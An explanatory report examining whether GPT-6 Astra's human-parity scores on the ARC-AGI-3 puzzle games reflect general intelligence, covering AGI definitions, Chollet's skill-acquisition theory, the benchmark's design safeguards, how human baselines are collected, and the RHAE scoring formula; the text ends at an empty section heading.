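# Do human-parity scores on AI benchmarks such as ARC-AGI measure general intelligence or skill at the test?

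## What do the companies claim, and what would the claim have to mean?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, uses to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of their own moves. The scoring favours players that need few moves. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% on the games in one test set-up and 62.7% in another, and that it had reached human parity in its use of moves. By 6 September the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, had both spoken of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though ARC Prize declined to go that far.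 In its loosest sense, AGI means AI as intelligent as a human being.

A benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which makes it possible to compare AI systems with each other or with people. What a score means depends on the rule. On a school exam, 80% usually means four right answers in five. An ARC-AGI-3 score is harder to interpret because it combines how many levels of a game a player completes with how many actions the player takes. The public is mostly interested in the scores of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which a few companies train at great expense. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors for GPT-6 Astra, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

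A frontier model cannot play a game unaided. It takes in text and images and puts out text, so other software has to show it the screen, turn its reply into a move, and control how much of its earlier thinking it can consult on the next turn. This software is called the harness. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes a harness as a set of tools that help the model with its task. That description fits many harnesses, but memory can matter as much as tools. Astra's two scores come from harnesses that differ in what the model could carry over from one turn to the next. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even when a headline names only the model.

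### The statements of September 2026

The phrase about parity comes from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who was quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, among endorsements from companies that had tried the model early. Kamradt said Astra had beaten the foundation's human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only that benchmark and one baseline, a reference number of actions that ARC Prize derived from human players for each level. ARC Prize likewise limited the comparison in its own report, where Astra matched people "by ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency". The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a saturated test, one on which the top scores are too near the maximum to separate systems, would not prove AGI. It wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

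OpenAI's announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists ARC-AGI-3 among the tests it saturates, but the launch materials make no formal claim to AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out. The claim to have reached AGI came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at a press briefing the same day. Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, Sam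 Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term", a remark that Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* set beside Brockman's.

According to Forlini, Brockman connected the AGI era with computer use, the model's skill at operating ordinary software as a person would. He did not base his claim on ARC-AGI-3. Showing that ARC-AGI-3 is a poor measure of general intelligence is therefore not enough to answer him, and his confidence is not evidence that the score measures general intelligence.

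Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September and congratulating OpenAI. He gave no definition, as The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations of AGI by Huang. In one, a March conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, the standard was an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg attributes that standard to Huang, but Fortune (2026), reporting within days of the conversation, attributed it to Fridman.

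Huang also has money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That doesn't make him wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes a more serious complaint from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, no result on ARC-AGI-3 or anywhere else could confirm or refute Huang's claim.

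### Parity, ability and generality

A sentence such as "Astra has matched humans" can express three claims. The parity claim is that Astra does at least as well as people on ARC-AGI-3. The ability claim is that Astra has what ARC Prize built the test to detect, roughly the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. The generality claim is that Astra is generally intelligent.

Good records can settle the parity claim. ARC Prize has to report who the human players were, under what conditions they played, and how it reduced their results to one number per level. It also has to report which harness the model ran in and how many attempts the published score is based on. The tasks must be free of errors, and the same scoring rule must apply to people and the model. Even then, Astra's parity would be only in the number of actions taken, because that is what the rule counts. The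 rule does not count time or money, so a system could need fewer actions than people and still cost far more to run.

Such records are not enough to support the ability claim, because the same score can have different causes. In an eye test, for example, an optician judges a patient's sight by the smallest row of letters the patient can read from across the room. A patient who has memorized the chart will recite the bottom row perfectly but may still be unable to read a road sign, so the optician can learn nothing about eyesight from the result. Such a score lacks what specialists in psychological testing call construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability that testers take it to measure. The "construct" is the ability itself, which nobody can observe directly, so testers have to infer it from performance.

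An eye chart measures vision in patients who have never studied it but fails for one who has, so a test's validity depends partly on who takes it. ARC-AGI-3 could likewise be a sound measure of learning in people and a poor one in a model with a very different history. People who learn unfamiliar puzzles quickly tend to learn other things quickly too, but researchers have to test separately whether the same is true of AI models.

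Several kinds of evidence would support the ability claim. The games would have to be new to the model in kind, not only in detail. The model should also do well on other tests that require quick learning, and its score should hold up when someone changes colours, layout or other features that shouldn't matter. It would also help to know that the model completes the games by working out their rules. If this evidence turned out badly, the parity claim could still be true, because the model would still have matched the human score.

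In OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt went beyond claiming parity and praised Astra for "how efficiently it learns" to solve novel environments. The 96% figure supports this claim about ability only if Astra needed few moves because it learned during the game, rather than because it was prepared beforehand.

Even if the ability claim is true, the generality claim would still need a definition of general intelligence and evidence from across the range that definition covers. Similarly, an eye test at six metres doesn't test colour vision or night vision. ARC Prize acknowledges this kind of limit in its own games, which have a "tightly bounded scope and format". Their mechanics involve no chance and their goals are closed-ended, whereas much of people's daily work is unpredictable and has no clear end point.

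### Definitions of general intelligence

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI when it can learn "any skill a human can" with no more effort than people need. This emphasis on learning goes back to François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test in 2019. Under this definition, a program's superb chess counts for little if it took millions of practice games to learn, because a person becomes a good player after far fewer.

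OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard separates two requirements in this definition, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. The definition does not consider how the system learned its skills or how much practice it needed. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In their reports on Astra, The Next Web wrongly attributed the looser wording to the Charter, and Forlini gave the threshold as "all" economically valuable work instead of "most". The difference is large, since a system could outperform humans at most of this work and still be worse than them at a third of it.

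Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a wider requirement, that a system be able to do any cognitive task people can, whether or not anyone would pay for the task. Another definition, which Roytburg calls widely cited, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that concrete, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a ten-point list that includes mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. The screenplay example supports the objection, since hardly any well-educated adult could write one of that quality.

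An ARC-AGI-3 score means something different under each of these definitions. Under Hassabis's, the games are one of a very large number of tasks a model must be able to do, so failing them would rule a model out, but passing them wouldn't show that it can do the rest. The closest item on Marcus and Brundage's list is the new video game, although an abstract, turn-based puzzle is much simpler than most games people buy. The score is not evidence of whether a model could write the screenplay on the same list.

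Under the Charter's definition, skill at the games matters only to the extent that it goes with skill at paid work. A system that had practised every kind of office work at enormous length might do most of it better than people, without supervision, and still be lost in an unfamiliar game. It could satisfy the Charter's definition but would fail ARC Prize's. A system that learns anything as fast as a person does, but that nobody has yet taught bookkeeping or law, would satisfy ARC Prize's definition and fail the Charter's. Evidence from work itself would be more relevant. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, the best result among the models it listed. OpenAI's results tables have no column for people, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms anyone who does such work for a living. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra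 as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

The score bears most directly on AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but even there a high score cannot show that a model is AGI. The definition covers "any" skill, so a machine falls short if people learn even one kind of skill faster than it does, and no single success rules that out. ARC Prize accordingly describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A model that masters ARC-AGI-3 closes one known gap, but others may remain. Whether Astra has closed this one is unsettled, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the plainer of its two harnesses, where Astra scored 62.7%.

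## What are the ARC-AGI tests built to measure?

The tests are based on a theory of intelligence that Chollet (2019) set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Researchers at the time mostly judged AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess or a video game. Chollet objected that developers can raise a program's skill without making it more intelligent, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by giving it unlimited practice. In the extreme case, a chess program could play perfectly by looking up every position in a table of correct moves, but it would fail as soon as someone changed a rule.

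Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency. ARC Prize still uses a short version of this idea, in which a learner is more intelligent the faster it turns its priors (what it knew about a task beforehand) and experience into new abilities.

### Degrees of generalization

A task can test learning ability only if it is new in some way, so Chollet graded systems by how much novelty they can handle. A system with local generalization can handle new examples of a task it has practised, as a spam filter does with new emails. Broad generalization extends to unforeseen situations across a whole family of tasks. A household robot would need it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has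 met before. In 2019, the only examples Chollet could point to were biological.

A situation can be new to a program even if its developers foresaw it and prepared the program for it. Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalization for handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before. This stricter standard keeps the developers' foresight from counting toward the score. In the technical paper for its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize uses this standard to explain why its official leaderboard focuses on general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the games.

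### The formal definition

Chollet also gave the theory a mathematical form. Leaving out some indices, he defines the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks as

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\,\right]$$

T is a task from the chosen range, and Avg is the average over those tasks. θ_T is the skill level the system must reach at the task, and ω_T is a weight for the task's value, which makes skill at different tasks comparable. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and P_C is its probability. In the fraction, P_T is the system's priors, and E_{T,C} is its experience, the relevant new information it takes in during training. GD_{T,C} is the generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training nor the system's starting knowledge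 supplies.

These quantities are measured by program length. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shortest program for solving some task has 1,000 characters. One system starts with knowledge worth 300 of them, gets another 300 from training, and has to work out the remaining 400 itself. Its fraction is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.67. A second system starts with 900 because its developers drilled it on near-copies of the task, gets 50 from training, and works out the last 50. Both systems end up equally skilled, but the second one's fraction is 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05.

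Nobody can calculate these values for a real AI model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program and a large model's knowledge isn't in a form that anyone can measure against a particular task. The ARC tests' designers therefore try to hold the formula's terms steady rather than calculate them. They limit which priors are useful, give every test-taker little experience, and make each task new. If that works, differences in score reflect differences in learning. But any priors a model has that the designers failed to exclude raise its score, and nobody can tell this from the score.

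### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

The first test has 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 800, half for training and half for evaluation, and kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours.

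In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one. The simplified version below uses R for red cells and B for blue cells.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
in       out         in       out         in       out
.RR...   ......      ......   ......      ..BB..     ?
.R....   ......      ......   ......      ......
......   .RR...      R..B..   .R.B..      ......
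......   .R....      RR.B..   .RRB..      ......
.BB...   .BB...      ......   ......      ...R..
......   ......      ......   ......      ..RR..
```

In Example 1, the red shape moves down two cells. This could mean that red shapes always move down two cells, or that they fall until something stops them. Example 2 rules out both, because the red shape moves one cell to the right. One rule that fits both examples is that the red shape moves towards the blue one and stops when they touch. Under that rule, the red shape in the test grid must move up three cells, a direction and distance that neither example contains.

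People find this easy because they see a patch of connected cells as one object and expect objects to stop when they collide. Psychologists call such early notions core knowledge. Chollet's list for ARC-AGI-1 covers objects, agents with goals, counting and elementary geometry. Vocabulary and facts about the world don't help, so training on much of the internet should give a model little advantage. Memorizing the answers to other puzzles doesn't help either, because each puzzle has its own rule.

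### What ARC-AGI-2 added

In late 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, began to solve puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 the following March to challenge this "test-time reasoning". The new puzzles look like the old ones but take more steps to solve. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape in the grid stands for something else. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 untrained people took part in trials to check whether humans could solve every puzzle.

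Both generations leave out a large part of learning. The designer has already chosen the informative examples, and the test-taker only has to find the rule behind them. Someone learning how a strange machine works also has to decide which button to press first, and perhaps work out what the machine is for.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game runs

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to do this job. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player has some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo command, and a click on any cell. After each action the game returns a new picture, or a short series of pictures if something moves across the screen. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which launched the games, promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The standard prompt does tell an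 AI model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but the model has to discover what counts as winning.

A player begins by trying actions and watching what changes. One key may shift a coloured block, for example, while another does nothing until the block touches something. The player uses these observations to infer the rules, guess which state of the screen would end the level, and plan a route to it. *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly names exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution as the abilities under test. An earlier ARC Prize web page for the preview games, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, listed memory too. Leaving memory out is a little misleading, because a player has to keep track of a game that can run to hundreds of turns.

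The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that shows the player the basic kind of interaction without words. Later levels combine the mechanics that earlier ones introduced. ARC Prize considers a game badly designed if it has a single mechanic and only gets bigger. The maze-like game tu93 also has guards and moving patrols. When the model Astra played it in a set-up that allowed writing programs, ARC Prize saw Astra begin with code for finding a way through the maze, then add rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols move. A player who has learned only to navigate will not get through such a game. The design rules call for at least six levels per game, although the scoring formula in the same paper assumes five.

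### The safeguards

The games may draw only on core knowledge, to keep a model from winning with what it learned from its training text. *ARC-AGI-3* permits notions of objects, geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. It forbids numbers, letters, recognizable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Drawing on the 2019 theory, ARC Prize argues that if a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how cleverly the developers encoded that knowledge.

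The rule limits what the games contain, but players can still draw on other knowledge. Someone who has played computer games for years may expect keys to move a character and some objects to be dangerous, though neither idea is on the list of core knowledge. A model trained on many descriptions of computer games may have learned the same patterns. Chollet conceded in 2019 that researchers might not fully understand core knowledge and that his puzzles might not capture it well.

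Every game must also be new, so that a player can't reuse a ready-made solution. To check this, ARC Prize tested whether one program could solve two of its games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, it considered the games too similar. The idea is sound, since a joint program can be short only when the games share rules, but the threshold is very lenient. If each game needs 200 lines of code, the separate programs total 400 lines, and the games count as too similar only if a joint program has 200 lines or fewer. Two games could share 190 of their 200 lines and still pass, because the joint program would have 210.

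This problem affects any pair of games. A program that solves both also solves the harder one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to that game, which is at least half the combined length of the two separate solutions. If every program were as short as possible, the check would catch only pairs with the same solution. Programs that people write are longer than necessary, so in practice it may catch somewhat more. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't report how many pairs failed. The check also compares ARC Prize's games only with each other, not with commercial video games, though the paper requires novelty there too. The variety of the games therefore depends more on their designers' judgement than on this check.

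Luck is easier to exclude. ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. Its software estimated the odds by mapping the states a game can reach and the actions that connect them. ARC Prize also ran random players for a million steps and required that they fail to beat any level after the tutorial. Random play can solve tutorial levels, and it solves the first level of one public game once in 355 tries. The threshold does not exclude systematic search. The two leading entries in a 2025 preview competition won by exploring as many actions as they could, and the better one learned to predict which actions would change the picture. ARC Prize relies on its scoring rule to counter this strategy, since every wasted move lowers the score.

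Finally, most of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are secret. ARC Prize made 25 public, keeps 55 semi-private, and reserves the other 55 for its yearly competition. Models play the semi-private games, on which Astra earned its 99.9%, through an outside interface, and according to the paper there is a small risk that these games leak. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public puzzles for each private one. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are also harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. If they closely resembled the public games, a developer could prepare a model for them, without seeing them, by training it on thousands of imitations of the public set.

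The format remains public, and since the preview in 2025 every developer has known about the grid, the colours, the actions and the existence of a hidden goal. The games are therefore no longer a wholly unforeseen kind of task for models built after the preview, and in that respect ARC-AGI-3 now falls short of the developer-aware standard. Outsiders also have to trust ARC Prize's handling of games they can't inspect. In *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, ARC Prize introduced a panel of academics to audit its testing and welcomed five AI laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. The audit is a sensible precaution because companies whose models are tested are helping to pay for the test.

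### Intelligence, or one part of it?

ARC Prize has described its tests in stronger and weaker terms. On its home page in 2025, it said that the benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". It went further on the preview page for the games, saying that people could declare that AGI had arrived once an artificial system learned as efficiently as humans. When the full test came out, Semafor reported a similar promise in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) made a weaker claim in *ARC Prize 2025*, writing that the series measures generalization from a few examples, which they called "a core aspect of intelligence".

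The weaker wording is easier to defend. Chollet did not present his 2019 definition as the only true one. It explains some firm intuitions, such as that a child who learns quickly is clever and a pocket calculator is not. But people also use the word "intelligence" for things that have little to do with learning a new skill. A doctor who weighs conflicting symptoms and arrives at a rare diagnosis may be using skills she acquired decades ago. One could reply that each difficult case requires a little new learning, but that stretches the definition to cover nearly all good thinking. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a sensible middle position. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

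One can accept the definition without accepting a threshold for general intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts the definition and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, "a scale of generality". On this view, human learning efficiency is an important point on the scale, chosen because humans are making the comparison. Passing that point on one set of tasks would not make a system different in kind.

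The theory identifies which influences test designers should control, but only evidence can show whether the puzzles measure even this one part of intelligence. Chollet listed as a weakness of his first test that nobody had established its validity, meaning how well scores predict performance at other activities. He wanted large studies of human test-takers and, once AI systems could solve the puzzles, research into whether higher-scoring systems were more useful in the real world. He also noted that the test didn't measure how difficult a generalization its hidden puzzles required.

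### Which skills do the games sample?

ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of "any skill a human can" acquire, and the games cover a small part of that range. They lack chance and open-ended goals, and ARC Prize concedes that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The design rules imply other omissions. The games contain no language, so they can't measure how fast a system would learn Portuguese or contract law. They measure little of what learning to drive requires, because nothing moves between turns. Each game is also meant to fit into a session of about 20 minutes, which excludes skills that people build up over months.

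Most of these gaps result from the safeguards. Human skills usually build on language, culture and years of earlier learning, and test-takers differ enormously in this background. A test that drew on it could not separate learning from prior knowledge. ARC Prize gave up breadth for a clean comparison, which is reasonable for an experiment. But the average in Chollet's formula therefore covers a narrow range of tasks, and a result from that range doesn't automatically hold for other tasks.

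ARC Prize argues that no single test has to cover everything. In a January 2025 post on its aims as a foundation, it said that it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and that future versions would shrink this gap "towards zero" (ARC Prize, 2025). Failure on such tasks is informative. Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026, so they lacked something that ordinary people have, whether or not one accepts the test's definition of intelligence. Success is less informative, because the designers chose tasks that exposed a weakness in the models of the time, not a random sample of human skills.

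### Counting moves and ignoring computation

The score counts a player's moves but not the reasoning behind them. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out, only interactions that change the state of the game count as actions. A model may spend an hour of computer time on a single move without lowering its score, which seems odd in a test that equates intelligence with efficiency.

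*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, but uses a single measure for all of them, the number of actions. It calls this an "opinionated decision" and gives three reasons for it: counting actions penalizes blind trial and error, reflects how much data and risk a player needed, and allows a direct comparison between people and machines. None of these reasons concerns computation or time, and the number of actions hardly reflects either, though it is a reasonable proxy for data and risk.

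The decision fits the older theory better than the newer paper. The denominator of Chollet's formula contains only information, namely priors and experience. He named computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one might reward in particular settings, but left them out of the definition. ARC Prize defends the count on similar grounds, saying that it measures "how much experience with an environment was required". Computation also can't fully replace experience, even when it isn't counted. A model can search through thousands of imagined moves once it knows the rules, but it has to learn the rules from real moves. Computation does help it learn more from each observation, for instance by checking many possible rules against the same few pictures. People's thinking isn't counted either, but they can't search or check rules on that scale.

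ARC Prize also replies by publishing the cost separately. Its *Leaderboard* plots cost per task beside the score and describes the relationship between them as a key measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize estimates that human participants received about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The comparison is rough, since the participants' fee pays mostly for their time. Counting only the electricity equivalent of what a brain uses, ARC Prize puts the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent per game. People are much cheaper by either measure, so Astra meets the standard of "as efficiently as a human can" in moves, but not in money or energy.

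### Plans for later tests

As of early October 2026, ARC Prize appears not to have announced a successor to ARC-AGI-3. In March, its co-founder Mike Knoop spoke of annual releases up to a fifth version, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In September, after Astra's result, ARC Prize said only that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build better ones.

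Tests like these would fill some of the gaps in the current games, especially the lack of open-ended goals, but they would also make human parity harder to define. ARC Prize could ask members of the public to play its puzzle games because the games require no training. Very few people can improve an AI system, and only after years of learning, so these tests could not compare AI with untrained first-time players.

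## How are human players' moves turned into a score?

ARC Prize found its first-time players for ARC-AGI-3 at a testing centre in San Francisco, where it held weekly sessions. They were members of the public of various ages, incomes and occupations. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation already had data from far more people. In July 2025 it put three preview games online, and within a month over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It decided not to base its scoring on this data, because a visitor could practise anonymously, log in, and then appear to be playing for the first time. After enough practice, some visitors finished a game in the fewest possible moves, which shows how well they remembered it rather than how quickly they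 learned it.

### The sessions in San Francisco

A session lasted 90 minutes, enough for about nine games. ARC Prize gave participants the same prompt as the AI models and told them which actions each game allowed. Participants had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level at any time, but they could not return to a finished level. After 20 minutes on a game they received a reminder to stop, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

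*ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished, regardless of how many moves they took. The prompt didn't mention saving moves either, so the data show how people play when they are trying to win, and they may be capable of winning in fewer moves.

A few participants seem to have misunderstood the bonus. They skipped quickly from game to game looking for easy ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions. It also counted play as an attempt only if it involved more than 30 actions and took less than 30 minutes. These exclusions affect the share of players who finish a game more than the standard for AI, which depends only on people who completed the level.

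ARC Prize's pages give slightly different totals for the number of participants in the study. The April 2026 post on human performance gives 458, *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486, and the September post on Astra gives "approximately 500". Exclusions may explain part of the difference, which doesn't affect the scoring. The number of players per game matters more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that exactly ten people tried each game, but in the data ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, one game had 54 players and the others had between 10 and 15.

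A game could enter the test only if at least two people, playing independently, finished all its levels. Most games had more than two finishers. If a game failed, its developer watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised it. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games and kept 135, though the 414 may include several versions of the same game. Humans can solve every game in the test partly because ARC Prize dropped or changed the ones that people couldn't solve.

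### One number for each level

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions, fewest first, and uses the upper median as the human baseline. If five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-placed player's count. If four did, the baseline is still the third-placed player's count, which is the higher of the two middle counts. People who failed the level are excluded.

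Because ARC Prize does this separately for each level, a game's baselines usually come from several people. The participant who sets the baseline on level 2 may have given up on level 4, and nobody may have played the whole game at baseline pace. Baselines for later levels also come from fewer players. In the public game sp80, five of the 12 participants completed level 4, three completed level 5 and two completed level 6. The baseline for level 6, the last level, is the move count of the slower of those two people, so one unusual player can shift it a lot.

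ARC Prize also keeps two stricter reference points. One is an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows how the game works. The other combines the fewest moves that any first-time player needed on each level. The difference between the two is roughly how many moves even the best newcomers spend learning the rules.

Any key press, click or undo that a player submits counts as an action. This probably includes clicks on empty space, even though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as an input that "affects the game state". In its account of the 2025 preview competition, ARC Prize counted nearly 350 fruitless clicks by the winning program as moves. Ignoring failed clicks would also leave out much of a player's exploration.

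The effect of restarts on the human baselines is less clear. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, some participants who had found a solution restarted the level to improve their efficiency. Restarting could help only if the abandoned moves weren't counted, yet the paper describes the measure as the total number of actions on first exposure, which would include them. For an AI agent, the restart itself also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). If people's abandoned moves weren't counted, some baselines are stricter than they appear.

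### The formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". Under the rules in ARC Prize's documentation, a completed level l earns

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

where h_l is the human baseline for the level and a_l is the number of actions the AI took. If both are 10, the level score is 1, or 100%. If the AI took 20 actions, the score is 0.25. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores 0.

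The level scores then combine into a score for the game. For a game with n levels, of which the AI completed the first k,

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The second fraction is an average in which each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. ARC Prize gives early levels little weight because they are easy and a player may pass them by luck. The first fraction, the weighted share of levels completed, caps E so that very fast play on some levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The total score is the plain average of E over all games.

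ARC Prize chose to score each level separately rather than compare the total number of moves in a game, because levels differ greatly in length. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 moves and level 1 fewer than five, so a player who used 10% more moves on level 6 would add as many moves to the total as all of level 1 requires. Separate level scores also show where in a game a model has trouble.

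### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15.

| How the AI plays | Actions on levels 1 to 5 | Level scores | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the baseline throughout | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| Takes twice as many actions on level 3 | 10, 20, 60, 40, 50 | 1, 1, 0.25, 1, 1 | 85% |
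| Takes twice as many actions throughout | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.25 on each | 25% |
| Beats the baseline by 10% but never finishes level 5 | 9, 18, 27, 36, none | 1.15, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15, 0 | 66.7% |
| Takes twice as many actions on level 1, then beats the baseline by 10% | 20, 18, 27, 36, 45 | 0.25, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15 | 100% |

In the second row, the weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 5 = 12.75, and 12.75 / 15 is 85%. How much wasted moves lower the score depends on the level. Thirty extra moves lower it by 15 points on level 3, about 6 points on level 1 and about 20 on level 5.

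The ceiling lowers the scores in the last two rows. The player who never finishes level 5 would earn 11.5 / 15, or 76.7%, from the level scores alone, but a player who completes only four levels can score at most 10 / 15, or 66.7%. In the last row, the level scores average 109%, and the ceiling reduces this to 100%.

A player must therefore finish every level to score 100%, but doesn't have to match the baseline on each one. ARC Prize's April post slightly overstates what a perfect score means when it says that an AI scoring 100% has beaten every level at or above median human efficiency. The last row is a counterexample. In a more extreme case, a player could take 100 actions on level 2, five times the baseline, and still score 100% by clearly beating the baseline on the other four levels.

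Under this formula, Astra's score of 99.9% means it must have completed every level of all 55 hidden games, unless some of them are far longer than the public ones. An average 0.1 points below 100 leaves a total shortfall of about 5.5 points across the 55 games. The public games have six to ten levels, and failing to finish the last level of a ten-level game lowers that game's score by 18 points.

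### The limit on moves

ARC Prize stops an AI model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level, because running a frontier model through the whole test costs tens of thousands of dollars. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this limit has a negligible effect on scores, since a level completed that slowly would earn very little credit. A model that took five times the baseline would score 1/25, or 4%, on that level.

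This is true of the level on which the model is stopped, but levels must be played in order, so the model can't play the later ones either. In the example above, a model that matched the baseline on level 1, solved level 2 on its 101st move, and matched the baseline on the remaining levels would score about 87% without the limit. The limit would stop it after 100 moves, and it would score 6.7%.

The example is extreme but possible. In September ARC Prize observed that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they "understand" a game's mechanics, so a model that understands them late might still play well from then on. ARC Prize's argument holds for models that never understand the mechanics, which probably described most models in March 2026. The limit can't have lowered the score of Astra's best run, but it may lower scores in the middle of the range.

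### Two versions of the cap

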